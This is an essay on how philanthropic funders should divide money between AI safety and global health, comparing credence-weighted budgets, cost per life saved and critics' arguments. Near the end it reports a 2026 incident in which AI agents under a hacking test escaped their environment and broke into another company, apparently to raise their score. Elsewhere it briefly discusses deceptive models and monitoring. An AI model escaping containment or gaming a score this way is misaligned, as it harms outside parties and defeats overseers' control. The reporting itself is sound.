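Open Philanthropy recognized in 2018 that allocating its budget in proportion to credence times stakes could give nearly all of it to one worldview. Its example assumed 80% credence in worldview A and 20% in worldview B, with 1,000 times as much at stake in B. Multiplying credence by stakes gives 0.8 for A and 200 for B, so B has 99.6% of the total weight. B would have more than half the weight at any credence above about 0.1%.

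The stakes in the real decision may be much higher. The update gives a chance of "easily over 10%" that its author would eventually conclude that preventing extinction is worth at least a trillion times more than if only the lives saved today counted. With a trillion in place of 1,000, even a 10% credence gives longtermism a weight of 100 billion, against 0.9 for the alternative.

Open Philanthropy agreed that longtermism had the most value at stake, and cited a 2017 paper by Greaves and Toby Ord that argues along these lines. It still planned to compromise between credence and stakes, and explained in a footnote that it did not know where, or to what extent, worldviews lack a common scale. If A and B have a common scale, B should get nearly everything, but if they don't, the factor of 1,000 is meaningless and the funder can rely only on its credences.

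Open Philanthropy never stated where between these two results it would end up. It proposed at least half of all capital for longtermist giving and about 10% for straightforward charity, but did not derive either share from credences and stakes. The methods that Open Philanthropy and Karnofsky mentioned as possibilities give very different answers to the 80/20 example:

| Method | Share for A | Share for B |
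|---|---|---|
| Credence alone | 80% | 20% |
| Credence multiplied by stakes | 0.4% | 99.6% |
| Average of these two results, if there is a 50% chance of a common scale | 40% | 60% |
| Minimax relative concession | 50% | 50% |
| Variance-normalised value | 88% | 12% |

Minimax relative concession picks the split that makes the largest loss to either worldview as small as possible, with each loss measured as a proportion of what that worldview could have had. The two worldviews are in the same position here, so each gets half. Variance normalisation rescales the worldviews so that the differences between the options are equally large under each. This removes the factor of 1,000, and the more credible worldview gets most of the money. The last two rows use Karnofsky's rate of diminishing returns.

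Someone committed to maximising expected value would reject the average in the third row. If there is an even chance that a common scale exists and that B is hugely better on it, she would give everything to B, because she sees no comparable loss from doing so if no such scale exists. To reject her conclusion, Open Philanthropy needs a reason not to maximise expected value at this level either.

One objection is that a speculative calculation begs the question against people who distrust such calculations. Greaves and MacAskill discuss a similar worry, that their probabilities are too arbitrary to be given any weight. They reply that some probabilities are unreasonable even when nobody can prove them wrong. AI work would do worse than bed nets, saving only 0.001 lives per $100, if there were only 10^14 future people, the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.001%, and spending $1 billion lowered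 that chance by only 0.001% in relative terms. They find this combination unreasonable, but admit that this is contentious.

They also consider a longtermist in the Middle Ages, who might have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, without ever thinking of promoting science. They propose including a catch-all possibility in the calculation for everything the funder has not thought of. This will not reassure someone who distrusts the whole method, because it only adds another entry to the same calculation.

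But dividing money by credence is not neutral either, since it assumes that the size of the stakes should make no difference, which longtermists deny. Open Philanthropy admitted that it knew of no method that would be fair whether or not the distrust is justified. The charge shows that maximisers have not refuted their opponents, but it does not show that AI risk should get any particular share of the money, such as 20% or 50%.

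Uncertainty about morality does not necessarily favour a balanced budget. A funder torn between moral theories may treat them like uncertain facts and multiply the stakes of each theory by the chance that it is correct. The theory with the highest stakes can then determine the budget even if the funder thinks it is probably wrong. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that some people would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so were over 99% likely to be misguided, and complained that they seemed to leave themselves no realistic possibility of changing their minds. The complaint is a little unfair, because they could still learn that AI grants don't work or that another risk is more urgent. But almost no amount of doubt about longtermism itself could change their budget.

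The same method would also require longtermists to defer to any new theory with still higher stakes. If a theory had a million times as much at stake as longtermism, and the funder gave it a 0.1% chance of being true, it would get 1,000 times the weight that longtermism would get at 100%. Limiting each worldview to a share of the budget based on its credibility keeps the funder from spending everything on one bad idea. Longtermism then gets no more than its share even if it is right, but that may be a reasonable tradeoff for a funder that expects to make mistakes in moral philosophy.

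### Can AI safety use the money?

The argument justifies giving nearly everything to AI only if it holds for the last dollar as well as the first. Greaves and MacAskill wrote when Open Philanthropy was spending under $30 million a year on AI safety and policy, and they limited their claim to a world that neglects such work. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its income on the best long-term projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a more expansive form, and reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

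Diminishing returns alone would not halt spending soon. At Karnofsky's rate, the tenth $1 billion would do about 6% as much good as the first. On the restricted estimate, that tenth billion would still save about 6 lives per $100, or 250 times as many as bed nets save. A shortage of people and projects is more likely to limit spending in practice.

Karnofsky expected in 2016 that returns would fall sharply above tens of millions of dollars a year. According to Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, the field at first lacked both talent and a clear idea of what to do. By early 2025, more capable AI models had made it easier to run useful safety experiments, and funding and talent had become the main bottlenecks in technical safety. Coefficient Giving published a detailed call for proposals, simplified its approval process and more than tripled its technical safety giving within a year.

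The training programme ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS) shows how the field's capacity can grow. The organisation first funded it in 2019, with a grant of $250,000, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, accepts 4–7% of applicants, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The low acceptance rate suggests that MATS could fill more places, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants would do valuable research.

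Money also cannot quickly fix the shortage of talent. Coefficient Giving competes for staff with AI companies, where some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year. It is considering higher pay and expects to help other safety organisations do the same. Part of a larger budget would therefore go to paying the same people more, though higher salaries might also draw new people into the field.

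Grantmakers' time is scarce too. Helping to found new organisations takes far more work per dollar at the start than expanding existing ones, but the new organisations could absorb much more money later. Coefficient Giving said it would put longer-term growth first if it had to choose, so it warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026. Its later forecast of over $1 billion shows that it could place the money, but not how much good the last few hundred million dollars will do.

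A longtermist who runs out of good AI grants can hire more grantmakers, pay for research into what works, or invest the money until better opportunities appear, instead of buying bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill defend both research and saving, and cite a historical return on risky investments of about 7% a year after inflation. A shortage of good grants is therefore a good reason not to spend the whole budget on AI this year, but a weak reason to reserve money permanently for other worldviews. Saving is less attractive if advanced AI is close, since the money might arrive too late to help.

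The chief executive, Alexander Berger, gives that possibility more weight than he used to, for reasons that don't depend on how many people will live in a million years. He writes in the March letter that he was initially sceptical that AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He also kept half-expecting progress to slow, and people who forecast an early arrival of human-level AI turned out to be more accurate than he was. He now sees continued fast progress as the default, though he notes that extrapolating recent trends can also drive bubbles.

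## If advanced AI is near, is AI risk a priority for people alive today?

If advanced AI could kill people alive today, a funder can want to prevent that without valuing the distant future. This leads to another objection to the split, that money reserved for present people should go wherever it saves the most of them, so AI grants should compete with malaria nets for that money.

Scott Alexander (2022), in *"Long-termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, told readers under about 50 that "unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know". He thought that longtermists and thoughtful people with shorter horizons would rarely disagree in practice. To find a disagreement, he had to imagine a choice between certainly rescuing 1 billion people from poverty and a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that kills 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, each option is worth 100 million lives to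 someone who counts only present people, while a longtermist would much rather prevent the war. But nobody is offered a certain rescue on that scale. Alexander suspected that people who fund other causes are usually giving weight to several moral views, and have not calculated that those causes do more good. That is close to worldview diversification, but his argument means the policy needs a better defence than the claim that AI threatens only future people.

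### What the 2018 policy allowed

Open Philanthropy never defined near-termism in a way that ruled out AI. In its 2018 update, it suggested two versions. In one, the funder judges a grant by how much good it does per dollar, counting only good that people could in principle observe within about 50 years. In the other, the funder also counts future generations, but only up to something like 10 to 100 times the number of people alive today. Open Philanthropy thought some work on catastrophic risks might qualify even if the funder counted only humans.

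Under the 2018 framework, if the near-termist bucket found better uses for its money than GiveWell's charities, a separate bucket for "straightforward charity" would still bring those charities up to about 10% of capital. Grants from that bucket could not rest on highly exotic or speculative claims. The framework therefore protected malaria nets from competition with AI within that 10%, but not in the rest of the near-termist money.

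### The break-even point

GiveWell (2021, figures updated November 2025) estimates that its top programmes saved a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets) on average from 2022 to 2024. The totals in GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* roughly match this range. GiveWell directed $427 million that year and expects the programmes to save about 86,000 lives, or one for every $5,000. The true cost is somewhat lower, because the $427 million includes grants that were not mainly meant to prevent deaths.

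At $5,500 per life, $1 billion spent on nets saves about 182,000 people. With 8 billion people alive, $1 billion spent on AI work does equally well if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by

182,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000023,

which is 0.0023 percentage points, or about 1 in 44,000. If the money lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points, it saves 800,000 people in expectation, at $1,250 each, and is more than four times as good as nets. If it lowers the risk by only 0.0001 points, it saves 8,000 people at $125,000 each, and nets are more than 20 times as good.

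Alexander did a similar calculation. He valued a one-in-a-million chance of preventing the apocalypse at 7,000 lives, which the kind of charity GiveWell recommends could save for $30 million. He thought that anyone with $30 million could probably lower the risk by much more than one in a million, but gave no evidence.

Two refinements change the threshold only a little. The first is to count years of life instead of lives, since malaria mostly kills small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered its standard for health grants to one healthy year of life per $100, so $1 billion spent on AI risk would have to save 10 million healthy years. If the average person has about 44 years left, that means saving 230,000 people, or cutting the risk by 0.0028 percentage points. The second is to use the cost of saving the next life instead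 of the average cost. In GiveWell's example, the first $1 million of nets goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves a life for every $5,000, while the next $2 million saves a life for every $8,000. A very large grant for nets would therefore do less good per dollar than the average suggests, which makes it slightly easier for AI risk funding to match.

The size of the reduction in risk depends on how likely the catastrophe is and what share of that risk $1 billion removes. The table gives the cost of saving one present life for different combinations of the two. Where the cost is below $5,500, the spending saves a present life for less than nets do.

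| Chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone | $1 billion removes 0.01% of the risk | $1 billion removes 0.1% | $1 billion removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.25 million | $125,000 | $12,500 |
| 1% | $125,000 | $12,500 | $1,250 |
| 5% | $25,000 | $2,500 | $250 |
| 10% | $12,500 | $1,250 | $125 |

Greaves and MacAskill cautiously assume a 0.1% risk and that $1 billion would remove 1% of it (top right corner). If only people alive today count, AI work is less than half as good as nets under these assumptions. If the risk is instead 5%, as in the survey of AI researchers they cite, AI work is 22 times as good as nets.

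Their cautious assumptions also give opposite answers under Open Philanthropy's two versions of near-termism. A cap of 10 to 100 times the present population lets the funder count 80 billion to 800 billion people, which cuts the cost per life from $12,500 to between $1,250 and $125. AI work then easily beats bed nets on cost. Open Philanthropy didn't choose between the two versions, so it had no settled answer on AI for its near-termist bucket.

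Even if AI risk is a priority for people alive today, that would not justify unlimited spending on it. If the first $1 billion cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points and returns fall at Karnofsky's rate, the second $1 billion would save lives at about $5,400 each, which is hardly better than bed nets. Someone who cares only about present people should stop there, whereas a longtermist with the same beliefs about AI would keep spending. Coefficient Giving already expects to pass the first $1 billion in 2026, so near-termist money might add little.

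### What estimates exist

Sceptics dispute the probability of a catastrophe, but the share of the risk that money can remove is even harder to establish. Nobody can observe the same decade both with and without the grants, so people have to rely on judgement.

In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. Shulman was an adviser to Open Philanthropy, but the paper is about government spending. They start from estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these give at least a 17% chance of a global catastrophe, which they define as one that kills at least 5 billion people. If the risk is the same in every decade,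 an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade, including vaccine development, systems for detecting new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and AI safety research. They expect these measures to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. To support this, they ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every 1,000 of them. They consider this figure conservative and think 0.5 points is a better estimate.

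A cut of 0.1 points would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is worth $1.27 trillion. If the benefit arrives only after ten years and is discounted at 7% a year, it is still worth $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of that benefit goes to Americans already alive.

This is a strong argument for government spending, but it doesn't show that the measures are better than bed nets. A 0.1-point cut in the chance that 5 billion people die saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at $80,000 each. A 0.5-point cut would lower the cost to $16,000 each. Both figures are far below the millions of dollars Americans will pay to save a life in their own country, but above the few thousand dollars for which GiveWell can save one.

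The average for the whole programme may also be misleading about AI, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. To save as many lives as the same money spent on nets, that $10 billion would have to save 1.8 million people, which requires lowering the risk by 0.036 percentage points. That is more than a third of the 0.1 points that Shulman and Thornley claim for the entire programme, but only 7% of their preferred estimate of 0.5. They don't say how much of the reduction would come from AI work. They expect the best measures in the programme to be much more cost-effective than the rest, and AI safety might be one of them.

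### How much do short timelines matter?

Forecasts of advanced AI are hard to compare because forecasters predict different things. Shulman and Thornley cite several:

- In 2020, Ord gave a 50% chance of AI at the human level across the board by 2120.
- In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build systems that can plan, strategise and outperform humans in important domains.
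- In 2022, the combined forecast of a group of machine learning researchers gave a 50% chance by 2059 of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

Alexander cites a faster forecast from the same period, in which Ajeya Cotra estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. Open Philanthropy used "transformative" for AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

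All of these forecasts are several years old, and AI has since advanced quickly. In Coefficient Giving's March 2026 letter, Berger says that new models were reaching benchmarks much faster than most experts or superforecasters (people with a proven forecasting record) had predicted. He cites METR, a research group that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. That length rose from seconds in 2020 to about half a day for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR was struggling to continue the series because the models could already do most of its tasks. Success at software tasks does not prove that AI will soon be able to do everything else, and Coefficient Giving says that Berger and Otis Reid, who leads its health work, have different timelines.

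The near-termist case does not depend heavily on whether the slower or the faster forecasts are right. Most of the dates above fall within a 50-year window, so AI risk could qualify as a near-termist concern even if advanced AI did not arrive by 2030. An earlier date would mean that more of the people affected are alive today, but a difference of a decade or two changes the result only modestly.

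The larger effect of short timelines is to put more of the risk in the next decade. If Ord's 10% is spread evenly over a century, the risk from AI in that decade is about 1%. If nearly all of it falls in that decade, the risk is about ten times as high, and $1 billion spent on reducing it would need to remove only about a tenth as large a share to match nets.

But a short timeline also limits how much of the risk money can remove. Training researchers and founding organisations are among the best things a funder can do for a young field, but they take years. A short timeline might therefore raise the risk tenfold while halving the share that money can remove, or reducing that share by much more. Someone who expects advanced AI soon might want the AI fund to borrow from the health fund, but that is a different proposal from counting AI safety as health work.

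Short AI timelines can favour buying bed nets now as well as funding AI safety now. Coefficient Giving generally expects that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone so much richer that poor countries need less aid, so it wants to spend its global health money sooner, while the need is greatest. It raised its 2026 allocation for GiveWell's recommendations to $1 billion mainly because it expected more money from Good Ventures and other donors, and secondarily because of fast AI progress.

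### Does a short horizon remove the doubts?

Near-termists mainly object that longtermism gives great weight to people who might never exist and relies on speculation about the distant future. The case for reducing AI risk to protect people alive today avoids the first objection because it counts only people who already exist. It partly avoids the second, since it needs no guesses about the settlement of space and people will be able to check a forecast for 2035 fairly soon. But it still depends on how much a grant reduces the risk, and knowing that the danger is near is not enough to estimate that reduction.

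The evidence for malaria nets is much stronger than the evidence for AI risk grants. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* gives nets an "exceptionally strong" rating because many high-quality studies have found that they work. GiveWell's cost estimates do vary, but in March 2024 it funded malaria medicine at around $3,500 per life saved in Borno, Nigeria, and at $6,500 in Togo, less than a twofold difference. The costs in the AI table above differ by a factor of 10,000. If no catastrophe has happened by 2040, it will also be hard to know whether the AI grants prevented one or there was never much danger. They therefore fit poorly with a standard based on observable good, even if their benefit comes well within 50 years.

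Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. Their case for pandemic work does not need such estimates. A pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century, and by one estimate COVID-19 cost the United States around $16 trillion. Lowering the yearly chance of another from 1% to 0.8% is therefore worth $32 billion a year, and the measures they propose cost less than that. A near-termist who wants evidence from past events could fund pandemic preparations but not AI safety.

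Such distrust is a good reason to discount the estimates for AI, but a weak reason to ignore them. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone would prefer AI work to nets if $1 billion removed a quarter of 1% of that risk. A sceptic who is confident that it would remove less is also making a judgement without much evidence.

Coefficient Giving can reply that its worldviews no longer differ mainly in when the benefits arrive. Its current explainer says that the Global Health and Wellbeing worldview generally prioritises evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people. The Global Catastrophic Risk worldview covers events that could cause extraordinary harm as well as those that could permanently limit humanity's potential, so AI work does not have to be for future generations. This largely answers the charge that the split wrongly treats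 AI as a far-future problem, although Coefficient Giving still lists timescales among the differences. But it also means that AI safety is outside the health budget mainly because the evidence for it is weak, so keeping it out will be harder to justify if that evidence improves.

### What else do present people want from AI?

The philosopher William MacAskill replied to Alexander that any agreement between longtermists and near-termists about what to do is fragile. People who worry about AI only because it might kill them could lose interest if progress slows. They might also care too little about other ways AI could spoil the long-term future, such as making bad values permanent. Or they might notice how much a well-behaved AI could do for them, decide the danger is small by comparison, and want to speed up its development.

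According to GiveWell, more than four million young children die every year in low- and middle-income countries. Suppose safe, advanced AI could prevent four million deaths a year. Counting only people alive today, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives in expectation, so a rough calculation suggests it would be worth delaying AI by at most 20 years. Bostrom's longtermist figure for the same cut was a delay of over 10 million years.

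Near-termists could fund safety research that makes AI less dangerous without delaying it, but they might oppose some longtermist efforts to slow AI down. So even if AI risk is a priority for people alive today, near-termists should not necessarily help fund every grant in the AI budget.

### A health fund prepares for AI

In 2026, Coefficient Giving invited applications for work on global health and wellbeing "in an era of transformative AI" and expects to spend $10–30 million. In its *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving admits that the vast majority of its work on health, science and economic growth has not focused on the possibility that AI will transform the world, and says that global health philanthropy has historically assumed the future will be much like the past.

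Coefficient Giving's call is for projects that prepare for such a transformation. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials and regulation may become the main obstacles, so poor countries might need more capacity for both. If AI replaces workers in call centres and outsourced software jobs, countries may lose an established route out of poverty, along with the tax revenue that pays for their health systems. Coefficient Giving also suggests research into how these changes should affect its cost-effectiveness estimates, such as how much weight to give health compared with income.

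This concedes that a health funder should take advanced AI seriously now. It also weakens the claim that health work must rest on firm evidence and quick feedback, because nobody has evidence from a world that AI has transformed. Coefficient Giving says it does not expect to resolve the uncertainty about which future will arrive, and plans to make different bets for different outcomes. It still requires applicants to show how their research would improve people's lives.

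But the call does not open the health budget to AI safety. Coefficient Giving restricts it to outcomes that are "not catastrophic or human extinction-level" and leaves potential catastrophes to its Navigating Transformative AI Fund. The call's funding is also at most 3% of what Coefficient Giving set aside for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026. Coefficient Giving says the core questions of global health work remain who is helped, by how much, at what cost, and compared with what alternative. Someone who thinks AI may soon kill people alive today would want it to ask these questions about both AI safety grants and bed nets, but the two do not compete for funding under this call.

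## Is even a limited share too much for a speculative risk?

Other critics think diversification already gives AI risk too much money. Coefficient Giving now spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on it, which is a lot for a danger that may not exist. The objection rests on three separate doubts: an AI catastrophe may be very improbable; preventing one may be worth far less than longtermists claim, even if it is probable; and a worldview may need more than clever supporters to justify its own budget.

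### Is a catastrophe likely at all?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will spread slowly through important areas of life, as earlier technologies did, and that people will stay in control of it. They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. In this scenario, an advanced AI acts against its developer's or user's intent and causes a disaster.

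Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when the true risk may be zero and further research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and later measurements resolved the uncertainty. More observation would do much less to settle the chance of a nuclear war in the next decade, so they don't count nuclear war as speculative.

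Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for doubt is the way organisations adopt technology. In one thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources to do so. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give that much power to a system that had not proved reliable in less important work. If a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them as quickly as possible, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. A deceptive AI might behave well until it had enough power to do harm, and researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. They would also rely on defences outside the model, such as secure infrastructure and financial controls.

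They don't trust estimates of the risk either. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no record of similar events, such as an insurer has of past accidents, and no precise model, such as a poker player can get from the rules. They rely instead on personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to start improving itself rapidly within two to ten years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, they reply that forecasts of nuclear war are also matters of judgement. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed tenfold about the yearly risk of dying in one. The AI Futures Project also doubts that cautious institutions will set the pace of adoption, citing a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for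 clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to introduce it.

The AI Futures Project's best example is COVID-19. In early March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated the growth in cases and people who thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world rarely changes that fast. The project's forecasters think dismissing speculative risks repeats the second group's mistake of treating deep uncertainty as safety. The comparison benefits from hindsight, since many alarms come to nothing, and the forecasters themselves mention the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. But they are right that not knowing a probability is no reason to act as if it were zero.

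Narayanan and Kapoor do want more funding for research on AI's risks, and a risk that research could show to be zero is a good candidate for it. They think current safety research concentrates too much on what models can do and too little on, for example, how criminals and terrorists actually use AI. They also favour early warning systems and other defences that would help however AI develops. A funder who agreed with them would change what its AI budget pays for, but might not cut it much.

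### Are the estimates thousands of times too high?

The blogger titotal (2026), in *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, gives a statistical reason to distrust the figures for AI. Suppose threat A has a 0.25% chance of destroying humanity and threat B has a 1% chance. A researcher overestimates A eightfold, at 2%, and gets B almost right, at 1.1%, so she wrongly believes A is the greater danger. When people rank many uncertain estimates, the top one is probably there partly through error. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, and it is worst for the threats people know least about.

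To measure the effect, titotal simulated a researcher who ranks 100 threats. In the simulation, threats that are ten times as probable are ten times as rare, and about two-thirds of the researcher's estimates fall within a factor of 100 of the truth. The threat she ranked first typically seemed about 60,000 times as probable as it really was. In one run, it appeared to have a 6.64% chance of ending humanity when the true chance was 0.00002%.

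The size of this error matters a great deal to a funder. The table starts from the median of 5% in the survey of AI researchers that Greaves and MacAskill cite, and counts only the 8 billion people alive today. The last column gives the cost of saving the same number of lives with malaria nets, at $5,500 per life.

| How far 5% overstates the risk | True risk | Present lives saved by removing all of it | Cost of saving as many with nets |
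|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 5% | 400 million | $2.2 trillion |
| 10 times | 0.5% | 40 million | $220 billion |
| 1,000 times | 0.005% | 400,000 | $2.2 billion |
| 60,000 times | 0.00008% | about 6,700 | about $37 million |

If the last row is correct, Coefficient Giving will spend over 25 times more on AI in 2026 than eliminating the risk entirely would be worth. If 5% is only ten times too high, the case for a large AI budget is still strong.

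The factor of 60,000 depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions. When titotal reduced the number of threats from 100 to 10, the typical overestimate fell to a factor of about 1,000, and it disappeared under a combination of more favourable assumptions. He assumed that true risks follow a distribution that earthquakes, wars and similar events often follow, but admitted that this was not a very strong argument, because nobody has data on the frequency of human extinction. His starting values also imply that only one threat in 100,000 has a true probability above 1%, so anyone who accepts them will find a 5% risk from AI almost impossible to believe, whatever the evidence about AI.

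The simulation therefore gives good reason to think that the true risk is lower than the published estimates, but it doesn't reliably show how much lower. Even so, titotal doesn't conclude that funders should ignore these threats. A disaster can be worth preventing even if it wouldn't kill everyone, and he objects most strongly to devoting all effort to a single existential risk, an approach that diversification also rules out.

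### What has happened since these arguments appeared?

Evidence up to 2026 counts against the view that AI would improve slowly. In his March 2026 letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that most forecasters had underestimated how fast new models would reach benchmarks, though experts came closer than superforecasters. He also cited early signs of AI doing substantial engineering work by itself, such as building a C compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

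This is less of a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor than it may seem, because their argument is mainly about how fast people put AI to use. But they also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, treats both predictions as already false or soon to be. It also points out that a technology whose effects are gradual at first can still turn out to be unlike earlier ones. Yet its author thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct anyway. Forecasters who were right about benchmarks may still be wrong about extinction, which requires much more than a capable model.

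Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get a higher score. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion with the help of an openly available AI model that reviewed more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, Jacobs (2026) reported in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*.

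The intrusion weakens the claim that developers will catch such behaviour in harmless tests, because this test caused damage outside the company. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected that agents trained to maximise a single score would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world. But the outcome fits their view that ordinary security can stop a misbehaving AI and that AI helps defenders too. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* that researchers considered the attack noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable.

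Several critics blamed people more than machines. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, wrote on X that talk of "rogue" AI mistakes a badly designed reward for autonomy. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, writes that OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the computer scientist John Thickstun described OpenAI's warnings of danger as a way to advertise the power of its technology. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Marcus (2026) quotes in *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, objected to a popular retelling of the story but still thought the story showed a need for much better testing and containment.

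These explanations are good reasons not to think the agents were malicious. But a catastrophe would not require malice, and safety funders also worry about careless companies. The intrusion shows that agents can pursue a narrow goal by harmful means that their developers did not intend. It doesn't show that they could withstand a determined effort to stop them, let alone kill everyone. OpenAI had also reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. Sceptics who thought that agents would never behave this way should change their minds, but those who doubted that a break-in could lead to human extinction have much less reason to.

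### How much is it worth to make this century safer?

Suppose the pessimists are right and the danger is high. Longtermists usually take this to strengthen their case, but the philosopher David Thorstad argues that it can do the opposite. Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, starts with a simple model in which every century is worth the same amount, v, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in each one. The expected value of the future is then

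v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a 20% risk in each century, the future is worth only 4 centuries. With a 0.1% risk, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a funder removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival secures this century, worth v, and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The gain is therefore

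f × r × v/r = f × v.

The level of risk cancels out because when the risk is higher, there is more of it to remove, but humanity is also more likely to die out soon afterwards. Halving a 20% risk therefore does as much good as halving a 2% risk. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century, and removing all of it is worth one century.

The model removes most of AI's advantage over bed nets when applied to Greaves and MacAskill's figures. Their restricted estimate assumes that humanity lasts a million more years and that $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which saves lives at $1 each. If the total extinction risk from all causes stays at 20% per century, humanity's expected future is only five centuries with 10 billion lives in each, or 50 billion lives. The $1 billion then saves 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, compared with about $4,000 for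 nets on their figures. AI work is still ahead, but by a factor of 2 instead of 4,000, and a modest error in either estimate could reverse the order.

A longtermist might object that later centuries will be better or more populous. Thorstad finds that this adds surprisingly little to the value of reducing risk when the risk is high. Removing a tenth of a 20% risk is worth half a present century if the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, and 4.5 present centuries if it grows with the square of that distance. If value is constant, even cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

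Thorstad (2024) argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that leading calculations contain three further mistakes, and that correcting them substantially lowers the value of preventing extinction. One is treating a small cut in the total risk over the whole future as easy to achieve. Bostrom, for example, estimated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth 100 million lives. If those lives are spread over a billion years, humanity has to survive 10 million centuries. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, it must keep the average risk below about 1 in 540,000 per century, which no grant made today can plausibly guarantee.

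### Is the danger temporary?

All these results change if the danger soon passes. Many pessimists believe that humanity is living through a "time of perils", in which it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, a humanity that survives can expect a future worth 10,000 centuries. Removing a tenth of the present risk raises the chance of survival by 2 percentage points, so the gain is

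0.02 × 10,000 = 200 centuries,

against 0.1 if the risk stays at 20% forever.

The table applies Thorstad's formula to longer periods of danger. Each entry gives the gain, in centuries, from removing a tenth of a 20% risk this century.

| Risk per century after the danger passes | Danger lasts 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
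| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3 |

The gains are largest only if the danger is brief and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first should do a lot to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die within the year and might do better to enjoy the time left.

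Thorstad doubts that the usual arguments establish such a fall in risk. Carl Sagan and Toby Ord hoped that humanity would become wiser, but Thorstad thinks they say too little about how this would happen or why it would make people so much safer. If nations acted together, for example, they would consider the harm to everyone instead of only their own citizens. But India and China each already contain over 15% of the world's population, so unity would make preventing extinction less than seven times as important to them. Even for a country with 5%, the factor would be only 20, whereas the risk has to fall 2,000-fold, from 20% to 0.01%.

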